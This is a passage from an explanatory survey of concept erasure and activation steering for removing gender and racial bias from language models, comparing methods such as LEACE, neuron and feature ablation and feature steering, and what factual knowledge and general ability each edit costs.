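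Those classifiers show how much could leak, and an ordinary classifier may leak far less. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained classifiers to choose between two professions, the answers revealed little about gender. A test in *LEACE* used a linear classifier that chose among 28 professions, and measured how much its success at naming people's professions differed between women and men. Erasure cut this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the classifier to the edited activations raised it to 0.158. LEACE does not guarantee protection against part of that rebound, because it equalises women's and men's average activations over all the biographies, while the gap compares women and men within each profession. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, so the two-profession case does not describe it.

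### Words that kept their neighbours

Researchers had evidence of leftover gender information well before these proofs. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two sets of debiased word embeddings. Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed the gender direction from one set. The other came from a training method that concentrates gender in a single entry of each word's list of numbers, so that users can drop it.

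Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that had leaned most male before debiasing and the 500 that had leaned most female, leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. They then used an algorithm to sort the words into two clusters without labels. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' embeddings, the clusters matched the original lean of 92.5 percent of the words, compared with 99.9 percent before debiasing. In the other debiased set, they matched 85.6 percent, compared with 100 percent for ordinary embeddings. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words with a strong gender lean predicted the lean of 4,000 others with 88.9 percent accuracy in the first set and 96.5 percent in the second.

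The edits changed how close each word was to "he" and "she" but left most distances between other words alone. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it. They worry about a résumé classifier that is never given "he" or "she" but learns to give higher scores to résumés with words typical of male applicants.

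Some of this closeness comes from similar meaning. Nurses and caregivers do similar work, so a good embedding should place the two words near each other regardless of gender. Grouping words by subject would partly reproduce the grouping by gender, and the clustering test cannot separate the two effects.

The pattern also appears in activations that depend on context. *Is Probing All You Need?* (Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty, 2023) applied RLACE to BERT and compared a linear probe with tests that involve no training. The probe's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 99.95 percent to 48.7 percent, which suggests that the erasure succeeded completely. But the correlation between a word's original lean and the leanings of its 100 nearest neighbours fell only from 0.638 to 0.601.

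### How much a nonlinear probe can still read

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, tested LEACE with a stronger probe, a multilayer perceptron, which is a small neural network that can learn nonlinear patterns. On GloVe word embeddings, the probe distinguished male-leaning from female-leaning words with 100 percent accuracy before the edit and 96.3 percent after it, where guessing would score 50 percent. They also tested BERT's activations for Bias in Bios, a set of about 400,000 online biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 occupations. There, the probe predicted gender with 99.4 percent accuracy before LEACE and 98.6 percent after it, where guessing would score 53.5 percent.

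LEACE had done what it was designed to do, and it barely changed the embeddings' general quality. Saillenfest and Lemberger measured this by comparing the embeddings' similarity scores for word pairs with human ratings. The correlation was 0.70 before LEACE and 0.69 after it.

Two nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, brought the GloVe probe down to about 53 percent, but the correlation with human ratings fell to 0.57 and 0.58. Saillenfest and Lemberger's own method did better, with 51.8 percent and a correlation of 0.64. It applies LEACE, then searches for a projection that makes the groups' whole distributions match, not only their averages. In the four-cluster example, this would mean removing one of the two entries, leaving both groups split evenly between 1 and −1. On GloVe, the method kept only 125 of 300 dimensions, while LEACE kept 298.

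These near-chance results depend on a single type of probe. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, describe a case where relying on one type would have misled them. After one attempted erasure, their neural-network probes performed at chance, but a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw curved boundaries, identified the category correctly about 80 percent of the time. When the researchers compressed the activations into fewer dimensions, the neural networks could identify it too, so the information had still been there and the networks had failed to learn it.

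Akbari and colleagues therefore train ten probes of these two types and report the highest accuracy, which is a stricter test. With the best of the older methods they tested on BERT's original activations, that accuracy was still 8 to 12 percentage points above chance.

### The price of hiding more

Obliviator, Akbari and colleagues' method, removes the category gradually. In each round, it trains a small network to reduce the statistical dependence, both linear and nonlinear, between the activations and the category. It then rearranges the result so that the next round can more easily preserve the remaining content. After each round, the researchers test how accurately newly trained classifiers can read the category and how accurately another classifier can do a useful task, such as naming a profession. They plot one accuracy against the other, and the slope of the curve shows how much task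 accuracy is lost at each stage as the category becomes harder to read, which a single score after the edit would not show.

The loss in profession accuracy depends heavily on the erasure method. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) compares its method with Obliviator on the biographies. With gender accuracy reduced to about 56 percent on BERT, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at about 56 percent, or 61 percent if it could use profession labels during erasure. The paper's method kept it at about 74 percent without those labels. On activations from DeepSeek-LLM-7B, a larger model, the paper's method kept profession accuracy at 76 percent with a similar level of gender accuracy.

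Simai and colleagues train two networks together. An encoder turns each activation into a stripped version that is meant to be statistically independent of the category. A decoder is trained to rebuild the original activation from the stripped version and the category label. If it rebuilds every activation exactly, those two inputs together contain everything the original did, so the encoder has removed nothing except the category. They prove that if the rebuilding is exact and the stripped version is fully independent of the category, the erasure is perfect, even against nonlinear classifiers.

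Real training doesn't meet either condition exactly, so the proof describes a target. *LEACE* conjectures that nobody can reliably hide a category from every nonlinear classifier without doing damage, unless they know in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, an activation could hold the category in encrypted form, which no practical probe would detect. Researchers can therefore report only that a stated set of probes failed to detect the category.

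These side effects were also measured in an easier setting than a working chatbot. In the biography tests, the language model has finished running, and a separate classifier reads one edited list of numbers per text. When Simai and colleagues steered a model as it wrote, they avoided replacing its activations with rebuilt ones, because small rebuilding errors can accumulate from token to token.

### Why proxies set a minimum loss

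Simai and colleagues also assume that everything else in an activation is independent of the category. Text about people rarely satisfies this. Occupations, colleges and interests are proxies: they carry useful information and also help to predict the group. Take 200 people, half of them women:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 80 | 20 |
| Engineers | 20 | 80 |
| Read as nurses after full erasure | 50 | 50 |
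| Read as engineers after full erasure | 50 | 50 |

Before the edit, someone who knows only the occupations can guess the gender of 160 of the 200 people correctly by calling every nurse a woman and every engineer a man. To hide gender completely, an edit has to make the same number of women and men look like nurses. It can do this by making 30 of the female nurses look like engineers and 30 of the male engineers look like nurses. Anyone reading occupations from the edited activations will then be wrong about 60 people.

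No other split does better, because the groups differ by 60 nurses and at least 60 people have to change before the numbers match. The result is worse if the activations contain only occupation, because the edit cannot treat female nurses differently from male ones. It has to make nurses and engineers identical, so a reader can only guess each person's occupation and gets about 100 of the 200 right. If each occupation were half women, full erasure would remove no information about occupation.

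Akbari and colleagues ran an experiment with the same proportions. They erased race from activations for tweets labelled happy or sad, using dialect (African-American English or Standard American English) as a stand-in for race. When the two dialects were equally common among happy and sad tweets, reducing race accuracy to 55 percent lowered sentiment accuracy only from 75.4 to 74.5 percent. When 80 percent of the happy tweets and 20 percent of the sad ones were in African-American English, the same degree of erasure lowered sentiment accuracy from 72.4 to 57.8 percent. The researchers had created this link between dialect and sentiment by choosing which tweets to include. An edit fitted to unrepresentative text can therefore destroy information that it could have kept.

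Akbari and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from DeepSeek-LLM-7B. When they used profession labels to guide the erasure, hiding gender in the model's activations reduced profession accuracy only mildly. They infer that the lost accuracy reflects links a particular model has learned, not necessarily links in the world. That may explain why the loss differs between models. But where occupation and gender go together among the people described, some loss is unavoidable, and a better model or method can only bring it closer to the minimum set by the counts. The name of a college such as Morehouse is so strong a proxy for race that hiding race means hiding most of what the name conveys.

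### Readable but unused

Fair decisions may not require complete erasure. A model can represent race without using it against an applicant, and it may even need to use a category to treat people properly, as in the synagogue's search for a director. On this view, an edit should stop the category from influencing the decision, and a probe's ability to detect the category afterward does not mean the edit failed.

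Saillenfest and Lemberger's results for tweets give this view some support. After LEACE, their nonlinear probe still predicted the dialect label with 84.5 percent accuracy, down from 88.0. But the difference between the two groups in how often a sentiment classifier gave them each label fell by about a third, from 0.26 to 0.17, and sentiment accuracy barely changed. FaRM and KRaM lowered the probe's accuracy to about 54 percent and the difference to 0.06 and 0.04, respectively, but sentiment accuracy fell by about 2 points.

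If a category can still be read from a model's activations, it can still be used in decisions. The profession classifier in *LEACE* regained much of its gender gap when the researchers refitted it on the same edited activations. The Mistral model that Karvonen and Marks tested treated Black and white applicants almost equally until the prompt described the employer. Simai and colleagues warn that too little erasure can give a false sense of protection, and that erasure doesn't guarantee fairness. Researchers therefore have to repeat any test of a model's decisions whenever someone retrains a classifier on its activations or changes the prompt.

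## What factual knowledge is lost

An edit meant to stop a model from calling every nurse "she" can also make it less likely to call a mother "she". Models need facts about gender for ordinary tasks. Limisiewicz and colleagues give the example of answering who was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize, and add that a chatbot should keep using a user's pronouns once it has learned them.

Two recent experiments gave conflicting evidence on whether an edit can remove stereotypes without damaging factual knowledge. In 2026, Veloso and Schütze switched off neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B, two open models from 2024, and weakened both stereotypical and factual associations. In 2025, Shan and Mueller switched off sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-9B, also from 2024, and reduced stereotypes about professions, while the model could still recognise names.

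### One circuit for nurses and sisters

Each prompt in GKnow, Veloso and Schütze's benchmark, contains one of five kinds of clue to gender: a pronoun, an explicit word such as "woman", a name, a noun that is gendered by definition, such as "sister", or a stereotyped term, such as "nurse" or "nurturing person". The model has to complete the prompt with a word or phrase of one of the other four kinds. "Mary identifies as", with the expected answer "female", counts as factual. A prompt counts as stereotyped if either the clue or the expected answer is a stereotyped term, as in "The nurse identifies as", or "She is a" with the expected answer "nurse".

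Veloso and Schütze used 6,992 of the benchmark's 91,490 prompts, concentrating on those that ask for a pronoun or a gender word. Tests on prompts that ask for a name or noun are less reliable, because the models give the expected word an average probability well below 1 percent.

They first looked for the *circuit* behind each kind of prompt, a set of connections between attention heads and layers of neurons that can do the task when the rest of the model is ablated. They ranked the connections by their estimated effect on the answer and added them in batches of 10,000 until the circuit recovered at least 80 percent of the model's performance. These circuits are small, since even 100,000 connections make up less than 7 percent of the total.

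Veloso and Schütze then ran each circuit on prompts it was not built for. In Llama, the circuit for prompts like "The nurse identifies as" recovered all of the model's performance on prompts like "She identifies as". Circuits built on words like "sister" also did well on stereotyped prompts.

Some of this overlap is expected, because both prompts end the same way and have the same answer, so both need the connections that process the sentence and produce "female". But the circuits also overlapped when the answers differed. Circuits for gender words recovered 77.2 percent of performance on average when the answer was a gender word, and 72.9 percent when it was a pronoun.

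A shared circuit could still contain a small part that handles only stereotypes, which an edit could remove. Veloso and Schütze had to switch off part of the model to find out.

### What fifty neurons cost

They ranked Llama's neurons by their contribution to stereotyped answers and set the top 50 to zero. The table gives the average share of probability on each of three possible answers, in percent:

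| Prompts | Expected gender | Opposite gender | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped, before | 67.7 | 28.9 | 3.4 |
| Stereotyped, after | 47.0 | 23.8 | 29.2 |
| Factual, before | 91.5 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| Factual, after | 79.9 | 12.4 | 7.8 |

The stereotyped answer lost about 21 points of probability and the factual answer about 12, so by that measure the edit did more good than harm. On stereotyped prompts, the probability moved to "they" or "person", which is a sensible answer for a nurse of unknown gender. But the balance between "he" and "she" hardly changed. Excluding neutral words, the expected gender had 70 percent of the remaining probability before the edit and 66 percent after it.

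On factual prompts, the same calculation gives 93 percent before the edit and 87 percent after it. Almost half of the probability taken from the correct answer went to the wrong gender. Llama originally ranked the correct answer first on every factual prompt in the test. After the edit, it ranked the wrong gender first on 5.5 percent of them and the neutral word first on 5 percent.

Veloso and Schütze also switched off 50 random neurons, which changed nothing, so the damage depends on which neurons are switched off. In a further test, they switched off 50 neurons that ranked highly on stereotyped prompts but not on factual ones. Every top answer stayed the same, and the average probability of the stereotyped answer rose slightly. The neurons with real influence on stereotypes were therefore the ones that also helped with facts. This is the study's best evidence that stereotypes and factual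 knowledge are entangled, although excluding the shared neurons also excludes many of the strongest, which biases the test somewhat towards finding no effect.

The amount of factual knowledge lost varies between models. In another version of the experiment, Veloso and Schütze set the 50 neurons to their average values instead of zero. In Llama, the expected answer lost 6.1 points on stereotyped prompts and 3.3 on factual ones. In Olmo, it lost 13.9 points on stereotyped prompts and 32.5 on factual ones, falling from 90.1 to 57.5 percent. For each point of stereotype removed, Llama lost about half a point on factual prompts and Olmo lost more than two.

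Some of the knowledge Olmo lost was grammatical. After "The nurse is nice, isn't", English needs a pronoun. Veloso and Schütze listed Olmo's ten most likely next tokens for prompts of this kind. When they switched off only five neurons, the number of personal pronouns on the lists fell from 308 to 130, and the number of plain verbs rose from 232 to 344. When the model no longer produces a pronoun, it avoids stereotyping the nurse only because it fails to complete the sentence grammatically.

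### Why a bias test misses the loss

Veloso and Schütze also tested the edited Llama on 104 gender sentences from StereoSet. With 50 neurons set to zero, the share of probability on the stereotyped completion fell from 65.3 to 62.6 percent, and the share on the opposite completion rose from 26.3 to 27.6 percent. Neither change was statistically significant. Someone who ran only this test would report a slight improvement and no harm.

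StereoSet could not have shown the harm, because it scores only sentences where an ideal model would have no preference. A model that gave "he" and "she" equal odds after every sentence, including those about mothers and kings, would score as perfectly unbiased. A test needs some sentences with a right answer to distinguish a model that has lost a stereotype from one that has lost factual knowledge about gender.

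Researchers had seen this problem in older models. Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar (2023), in *DiFair*, collected 2,506 sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit and blanked out one gendered word in each. In 984 of them, the rest of the sentence settles the gender, and in the other 1,522 it does not. For each sentence, they took the gap between the probabilities of the likeliest male word and the likeliest female word. A model's specific score, *s*, is its average gap where the gender is settled. Its neutral score, *n*, is 1 minus its average gap where the gender is open. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

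2*sn* / (*s* + *n*)

The total is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which stays close to the lower one, so perfect neutrality can't make up for lost knowledge. The original BERT-base scored 58.0 on specific sentences and 63.9 on neutral ones, for a total of 60.8 out of 100. One debiasing method, Auto-Debias, raised the neutral score to 91.8 but cut the specific score to 13.9, which lowered the total to 24.2. Retraining BERT on text with the gendered words swapped gave a neutral score of 86.4 and a specific score of 34.1, for a total of 48.9. Gentler methods left the total roughly unchanged. A person who took the same test scored 93.9.

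DiFair's specific score measures the size of the gap but not its direction, so a model that confidently filled in "he" for a mother would get a perfect score. GKnow avoids this problem by specifying the expected answer for every prompt.

In *Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to race and religion. They used GPT-4 to write simple facts about social groups, such as that mothers give birth, and checked them by hand. Their retention score is the percentage of these facts on which a model gives the same answer before and after an edit. INLP, which removes one direction after another, scored 67 percent on the gender facts in BERT and 61 percent in GPT-2.

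For race, INLP kept 100 percent of the facts in BERT, but only because it had almost no effect on the bias. BERT chose the stereotyped option on StereoSet 57.0 percent of the time before the edit and 57.4 percent after it. A retention score is therefore only informative alongside a bias score, and vice versa.

Chen and colleagues' own method, FAST, adds a small network to one layer. They train it to make a stereotyped statement and its counterpart equally probable, with penalties for changing the model's other predictions. In BERT, FAST reduced stereotyped choices about gender from 60.3 to 51.2 percent and kept 96 percent of the facts. When they dropped one of the penalties, the bias score was just as good, but retention fell to 44 percent. In Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, the full method reduced stereotyped choices from 66.3 to 55.7 percent and kept 79 percent of the facts, so about one answer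 in five changed.

### Features that spared the names

Shan and Mueller used the name task to check Gemma-2-9B's knowledge. They set the chosen features to zero at the last token of each name or profession and asked the model to label each one again. They measured the skew in its profession labels with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the labels split evenly.

The table shows some of the results. The first column gives the task used to choose the features and whether the features were ranked by attribution (effect on the answer) or by correlation with the group.

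| Features removed | Names labelled correctly | Change in skew for professions |
|---|---|---|
| Race, names, attribution | 94.9% → 92.9% | −34% |
| Race, professions, attribution | 94.9% → 94.3% | −23% |
| Race, professions, correlation | 94.9% → 81.1% | +11% |
| Gender, names, attribution | 87.3% → 88.0% | −6% |
| Gender, professions, attribution | 87.3% → 87.3% | −3.5% |

When attribution was used to choose which features to remove, the model kept nearly all of its ability to label names, and its labels for professions became more even. Stereotypes about professions fell most when the removed features were those with the largest estimated effect on the name task. This is surprising, because one would expect removing those features to damage the labelling of names. Perhaps the model has so many overlapping ways of recognising names that it can still label them after losing a hundred features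 per layer.

The averages hide a lot of variation between professions. For gender, the labels on most professions did not change, and the 6 percent came from a few jobs such as cook and CEO. For race, the labels became much more even for engineers, developers and sheriffs, but more skewed for janitors and carpenters. The worst choice was to remove features that appeared on both the attribution and correlation lists for race names, which left name accuracy intact and nearly doubled the skew for professions.

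Shan and Mueller also tried the gender edit on Winogender, a set of 720 sentences that test whether the model can tell whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of them, the pronoun does not match the usual gender of the occupation. Removing attributed features raised accuracy on those 240 from 69.6 to 79.6 percent and overall accuracy from 78.5 to 81.4 percent. The Winogender sentences were not used to choose the features. But the context in each sentence determines the answer, so the test does not show whether the model still knows that a sister is a "she".

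#### Prior collapse

The results differed on the education task, in which Shan and Mueller asked how much schooling each profession requires and compared the answers with US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. These questions have something close to a right answer, so a larger gap between the answers and the figures means lost knowledge as well as bias.

Removing the attributed features made the gap 75 percent larger, because the model began to answer "Bachelor" for almost everything. The share of teachers it labeled "Master" fell from a quarter to zero. Before the edit, it labeled counselors "Master" 75 percent of the time. Afterwards, it labeled them "Bachelor" 86 percent of the time and "High school" the rest. Shan and Mueller call this *prior collapse*. Without the features that connect a profession to its requirements, the model falls back on its prior, the answer it would give with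 no information about the job.

Removing correlated features instead shrank the gap by 31 percent, moving the overall distribution closer to the official figures, but it made the answers for lawyers worse. Before the edit, the model gave every lawyer a doctoral degree, which is roughly right in the United States, where lawyers normally hold a Juris Doctor. Afterward, it did so only 43 percent of the time and split the rest between bachelor's and master's degrees.

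The edits for gender and race also made Gemma worse at identifying what training a job requires. Removing the attributed features for gender stereotypes about professions increased the education gap by 34 percent, and the matching edit for race increased it by 19 percent. The gender edit left every measure of name recognition intact, so Gemma still identified Mary as probably a woman. Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotypes and recognition use independent mechanisms. Their education results suggest a narrower conclusion, that stereotypes about professions can be separated from names more easily than from other knowledge about professions.

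### Why the two results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the size of the edits. Shan and Mueller's best gender edit reduced the skew for professions by 6 percent. Veloso and Schütze also tried a small edit, switching off 10 neurons in Llama instead of 50. The probability of the stereotyped answer fell by 4 points, and the model still ranked the correct answer first on 98.9 percent of factual prompts. If they had tried only this edit and counted only top answers, they too could have reported a modest reduction in stereotyping with almost no loss of factual knowledge. The serious losses came with the larger edit. But edit size doesn't explain the race result, in which Gemma's skew fell by a third and its accuracy on names fell by only 2 points.

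The two teams also measured different things. Veloso and Schütze tracked probabilities, which can fall before any answer changes. Shan and Mueller counted correct labels, so a model whose confidence in the correct label fell from 95 to 55 percent would show no loss. Their name test was also easy, because the prompt listed the labels to choose from and the Asian names were drawn from first names with a probability above 0.7 of belonging to an Asian person. The link from a name to a race is statistical, while the link from "sister" to "she" is part of the word's meaning, so an edit could damage one without damaging the other.

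Features may also be better targets than neurons. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate concepts that share a neuron. One neuron in Olmo, for example, raises "handsome" and lowers "she" for both nurses and sisters. Both teams chose their targets with integrated gradients, so the ranking method alone cannot explain the difference.

It is unclear what Shan and Mueller's features represent. Those they describe respond to dates, numbers, technical terms and computer code, and none responds to race or gender. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model treats formal language as a sign of competence and links competence to particular groups. But some of these features may just help the model fill in a list. Results from the reversed prompt, which puts the label before the name, give this explanation some support. With that prompt, every race edit lowered the accuracy on names and increased the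 skew for professions. If a feature represented a racial stereotype, the effect of editing it should not depend so heavily on whether the label comes first or second.

Finally, the studies used different models, and Olmo's heavy losses show how much the choice of model can matter. Shan and Mueller wanted to repeat their ablations on Llama, but the available sparse autoencoders gave attribution scores too low to use. The next experiment should be to run GKnow's factual prompts on Gemma-2-9B with the features removed. If "sister" still led to "she" after an edit strong enough to halve the stereotypes, the case for removing features would be much stronger.

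### Sparing factual gender on purpose

Limisiewicz and colleagues tried to protect the facts directly. Their 2025 weight edit, 2DAMA, leaves the directions that mainly carry factual gender in place. They compared it with the same edit without this protection, using their two coefficients for the effects of stereotype and factual gender on the choice between "he" and "she". The table gives the percentage by which each coefficient fell:

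| Model | Stereotype, unprotected | Factual, unprotected | Stereotype, 2DAMA | Factual, 2DAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50 | 45 | 45 | 40 |
| Llama 2 13B | 60 | 51 | 51 | 36 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68 | 53 | 47 | 37 |

In the smallest model, protecting factual gender made little difference beyond weakening the whole edit. In Llama 2 13B, it preserved 15 more points of factual gender but lost 9 points of stereotype reduction. In Llama 3 8B, it lost more stereotype reduction than it preserved factual gender. The method looks better on WinoBias, the pronoun test, where the protected and unprotected edits reduced the advantage of stereotyped sentences by almost the same amount in all three models. Still, every protected edit removed more than a third of the effect of factual gender, which the method was designed to keep.

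Editing Llama 2 13B can preserve some factual gender knowledge because, in the model's activations, factual gender is concentrated in a few directions that correlate with it strongly, while stereotypes are spread thinly over many. The protection is incomplete because the rest of the factual signal is in directions that also carry stereotypes. In each layer they edited, Limisiewicz and colleagues kept between 12 and 22 directions and erased between 304 and 782. This removed about 99 percent of the layer's covariance with stereotypes and between 54 and 69 percent of its covariance with factual gender.

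Protection matters more in translation. English "doctor" has no gender, but German requires a choice between "der Arzt" and "die Ärztin", and the correct choice often depends on a pronoun elsewhere in the sentence. Limisiewicz and colleagues edited ALMA-R 13B, a translation model built on Llama 2, and compared how accurately it translated words for men and for women. From English to Czech, the original model's accuracy was 2.1 points higher for men. The unprotected edit made translations less stereotyped but widened this gap to 17.7 points, presumably because a model that represents gender more weakly defaults to masculine forms.

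With the 2DAMA setting that protects factual gender most, the accuracy gap between men and women was 7.2 points, and the edit still removed some of the stereotyping. In German, that setting overshot and left the model 10.1 points more accurate on women. A less protective setting gave a gap of 3.3 points, close to the original 3.7. Developers would have to tune the protection separately for each language, using test sentences with known genders.

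### Statistics that are also stereotypes

The facts discussed so far are true by definition, or nearly so. Many other links are harder to classify because they hold for a group as a whole but not for many of its members. Illness is the clearest example. Some diseases are more common in one group than another, and a model that has lost this fact is a worse source on public health. But it is a mistake, and possibly a harmful one, for a model to assume that a particular person has the disease because of their race.

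Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a test around this distinction in *Fact-or-Fair*. They took 19 US statistics by race and gender, including rates of diabetes, HIV, cancer, poverty and crime. For each one, they asked models which group has the highest or lowest rate, and scored the answers for accuracy. They also wrote scenarios about individuals described only by name, age, gender and race. In one, a security guard is deciding which of four people is least likely to have shoplifted. An ideal model picks each group equally often in these scenarios.

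Huang and colleagues prove that no model can be both accurate and even-handed in the same set of answers. Suppose a question has *k* possible answers and the model is right with frequency *a*. The most even distribution it can have puts *a* on the right answer and spreads the rest equally. Scaled so that 1 means perfectly even, the evenness (entropy) of that distribution is

−[*a* log *a* + (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1))] / log *k*

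With two groups, a model that is right half the time can score 1, one that is right 90 percent of the time can score at most 0.47, and one that is always right scores 0. This trade-off applies only if the same answers have to meet both standards, so a model can do well on both when each is tested with a different kind of question. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o averaged 75 out of 100 on the statistics and 97 on the scenarios. All six language models scored above 97 on fairness. They were much weaker on the facts about race, with 40 to 55 percent correct where guessing would give 25. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to organisations defining racial groups in different ways.

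A model can store a group's rate without applying it to individuals, but this separation weakens when the prompt states the rate. When the prompt gave the relevant statistic before the scenario and asked who was most likely to fit, GPT-4o picked someone from the racial group with the highest rate about 50 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance.

In medicine, group statistics can be relevant to an individual, which is a reason to question Huang and colleagues' standard that they should not be generalised to individuals. One of the scenarios Huang and colleagues use for image models concerns the risk of severe COVID-19 in a clinic. Suppose an illness affects 2 percent of one group and 1 percent of another, and a screening test catches 90 percent of cases but wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy people. Of 10,000 people in the first group, the test flags 180 who are ill and 490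 who are not, so a positive result means a 27 percent chance of illness. In the second group, it flags 90 who are ill and 495 who are not, so the chance is 15 percent. A doctor who ignored this difference would be worse informed, although the patient's group would no longer matter if a follow-up test settled whether the patient was ill. The shoplifting case is different because suspecting people by race wrongs those who are innocent, whatever the statistics are. The reason to be even-handed there is moral, and a model could be even-handed without an edit that deleted the statistics.

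Some definitions of bias would rule out accurate distinctions between groups. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) defines one kind of unbiased model as one whose output stays about the same when only the group in the prompt changes. Applied to every prompt, this definition would treat a model as biased for reporting different disease rates for different groups, or for using different pronouns after "mother" and "father". Under the paper's other definition, an unbiased model does not favour one group when it guesses who a "doctor" or "nurse" is. This definition is safer because a model can satisfy it and still report how many nurses are women.

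Even that figure varies by country and period. Limisiewicz and colleagues note that in 2021 women made up more than 70 percent of doctors in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia but only 36 percent in the United States. Associating "doctor" with "he" therefore roughly matches the American statistics but contradicts the Baltic ones. Zakizadeh and colleagues found that putting an earlier date in a gender-neutral sentence made most of their models lean more towards one gender. They treat this as a spurious correlation, though it would be a fair guess for a sentence about a judge in 1925. Retraining BERT-large on gender-swapped text largely removed the effect of dates, but it also cut the model's score on sentences with a definite gender from 64.8 to 44.3.

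A good edit would therefore keep the statistic in the model, along with the place and date it applies to, and change only when the model uses it. The edited model should still report which group has a higher rate of an illness, and consider that rate when a diagnosis is uncertain. It should not raise the illness with a patient whose tests have ruled it out, or use the statistic against a job applicant. Moving every activation to the midpoint between two groups cannot do this, because it makes the same change whether the model is answering a question about public health or making a decision about one person.

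*Acmite* (2026) moves towards a more selective edit. It trains a small adapter against gender stereotypes and switches it on only when the input is similar enough to a stored set of stereotype concepts. Otherwise the original model answers, which should protect most unrelated facts. Facts that concern the same subject as a stereotype are harder to protect. "What share of nurses are women?" and "The nurse said that" are both about nurses and gender, so a similarity measure may well switch the adapter on for both. Huang and colleagues' paired questions would be a good test of such an edit because each pair uses the same statistic in a factual question about a group and in a question that could lead the model to judge a person.

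## What general ability is lost

Editing gender, race or religion inside a model can also make it worse at unrelated tasks, such as answering a chemistry question or writing a readable paragraph. Published results may understate this loss. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* warns that many papers on steering either don't measure it or measure it in ways that make it look smaller.

### Twenty-nine features in Claude 3 Sonnet

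Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested how steering affects general ability in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that newer ones have since replaced. The researchers picked 29 of the millions of features a sparse autoencoder had found in the model, most of them related to bias, discrimination, neutrality or political views. They added a multiple of each feature's direction to the model's activations, varied that multiple (the *steering factor*) from −20 to 20, and tested the model on MMLU and PubMedQA, a test of biomedical knowledge.

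Steering factors between −5 and 5 had little effect on accuracy in either test. Outside that range, accuracy fell steeply and the model sometimes became unusable. The range was the same for all 29 features on MMLU, which suggests that the damage depends more on the size of the push than on the concept. The limits of the range are approximate because the researchers tried only nine factors. They also estimated accuracy from ten sampled answers per question, so they could have missed a small loss inside the range. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a newer steering method, with repetition rising sharply once the push passes a certain strength. Its remedy is to keep the activation's projection within the feature's normal range.

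Even inside the safe range, the features' labels poorly predicted their effects. As the researchers raised a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5, the gender bias score on BBQ rose by 10 percent and the age bias score by 13 percent. The labels describe the texts that activate a feature, so a feature that is active in discussions of gender bias may increase the model's focus on gender rather than reduce its bias. That doesn't explain the rise in age bias, since questions about age don't necessarily activate the feature.

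*Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) gives an example in which the same feature was steered while the model was asked to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, the model offered six endings, five with "she" or "her" and one with "he". At a steering factor of 5, it gave one ending, with "she", and added a comment about women in nursing. At 12, it ignored the request and talked about women in elementary teaching. A factor of 5 barely affects MMLU, but in this example it already made the answer less useful and more one-sided.

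Turning up either "neutrality and impartiality" or "multiple perspectives and balance" lowered the bias score in all nine BBQ categories. At a factor of 5, the multiple perspectives feature reduced the age score by 17 percent and the disability score by 7 percent, but the overall score by only about 3 percent. It left BBQ accuracy intact. The neutrality feature lowered accuracy slightly, possibly because a more neutral model picks "cannot tell" even when the text contains the answer.

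Political features had side effects too. Raising a feature for opposition to abortion from −5 to 5 increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percent, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs increased them by only 3.9 percent. Prompts had similar effects. When Durmus and colleagues told the model to be generally against abortion, it chose anti-immigration answers 51 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent when they told it to generally support abortion rights. The model seems to have learned that these opinions go together, so changing one shifts the other with either method.

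### The midpoint edit and Gemma-3

Karvonen and Marks measured the cost of a gentler edit, which moves each activation to the midpoint between groups for race and gender at once. They ran MMLU on four open models before and after it:

| Model | Points lost | Score before the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 3.71 | 73.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.11 | 77.3% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.48 | 75.7% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.10 | 79.9% |

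The loss is negligible in Mistral and small in Gemma-2. In Gemma-3 12B it is larger than the drop in MMLU score suggests, because guessing on the four-option questions would score about 25 percent. The edit removed almost 8 percent of the model's margin above that level.

Zeroing the same directions disabled the Gemma-3 models, and Karvonen and Marks suspect that the models' large activations were the reason. When activations are large, both groups' average projections can be very far from zero. In the earlier example, the averages were 4 and 1. Zeroing moves them by 4 and 1, and the midpoint edit moves each by 1.5, so the two edits are similar in size. In a model with much larger activations, the averages might be 1,004 and 1,001. The midpoint edit would still move each by 1.5, but zeroing would move them by about 1,000 at every token and every layer. The later layers would then receive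 activations far outside the range that occurred in training, as they do at extreme steering factors.

Large activations may also explain why the midpoint edit hurt Gemma-3 more than the other models. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) lists an elevenfold norm ratio (the norm is an activation's length) for the first token at layer 7 of Gemma-3 12B. The midpoint comes from averages over all tokens, so it could be far from that token's projection, and the edit would then shift the token a long way. Karvonen and Marks found that scaling down the direction's most variable entries reduced the MMLU loss in Gemma-3, which fits this explanation.

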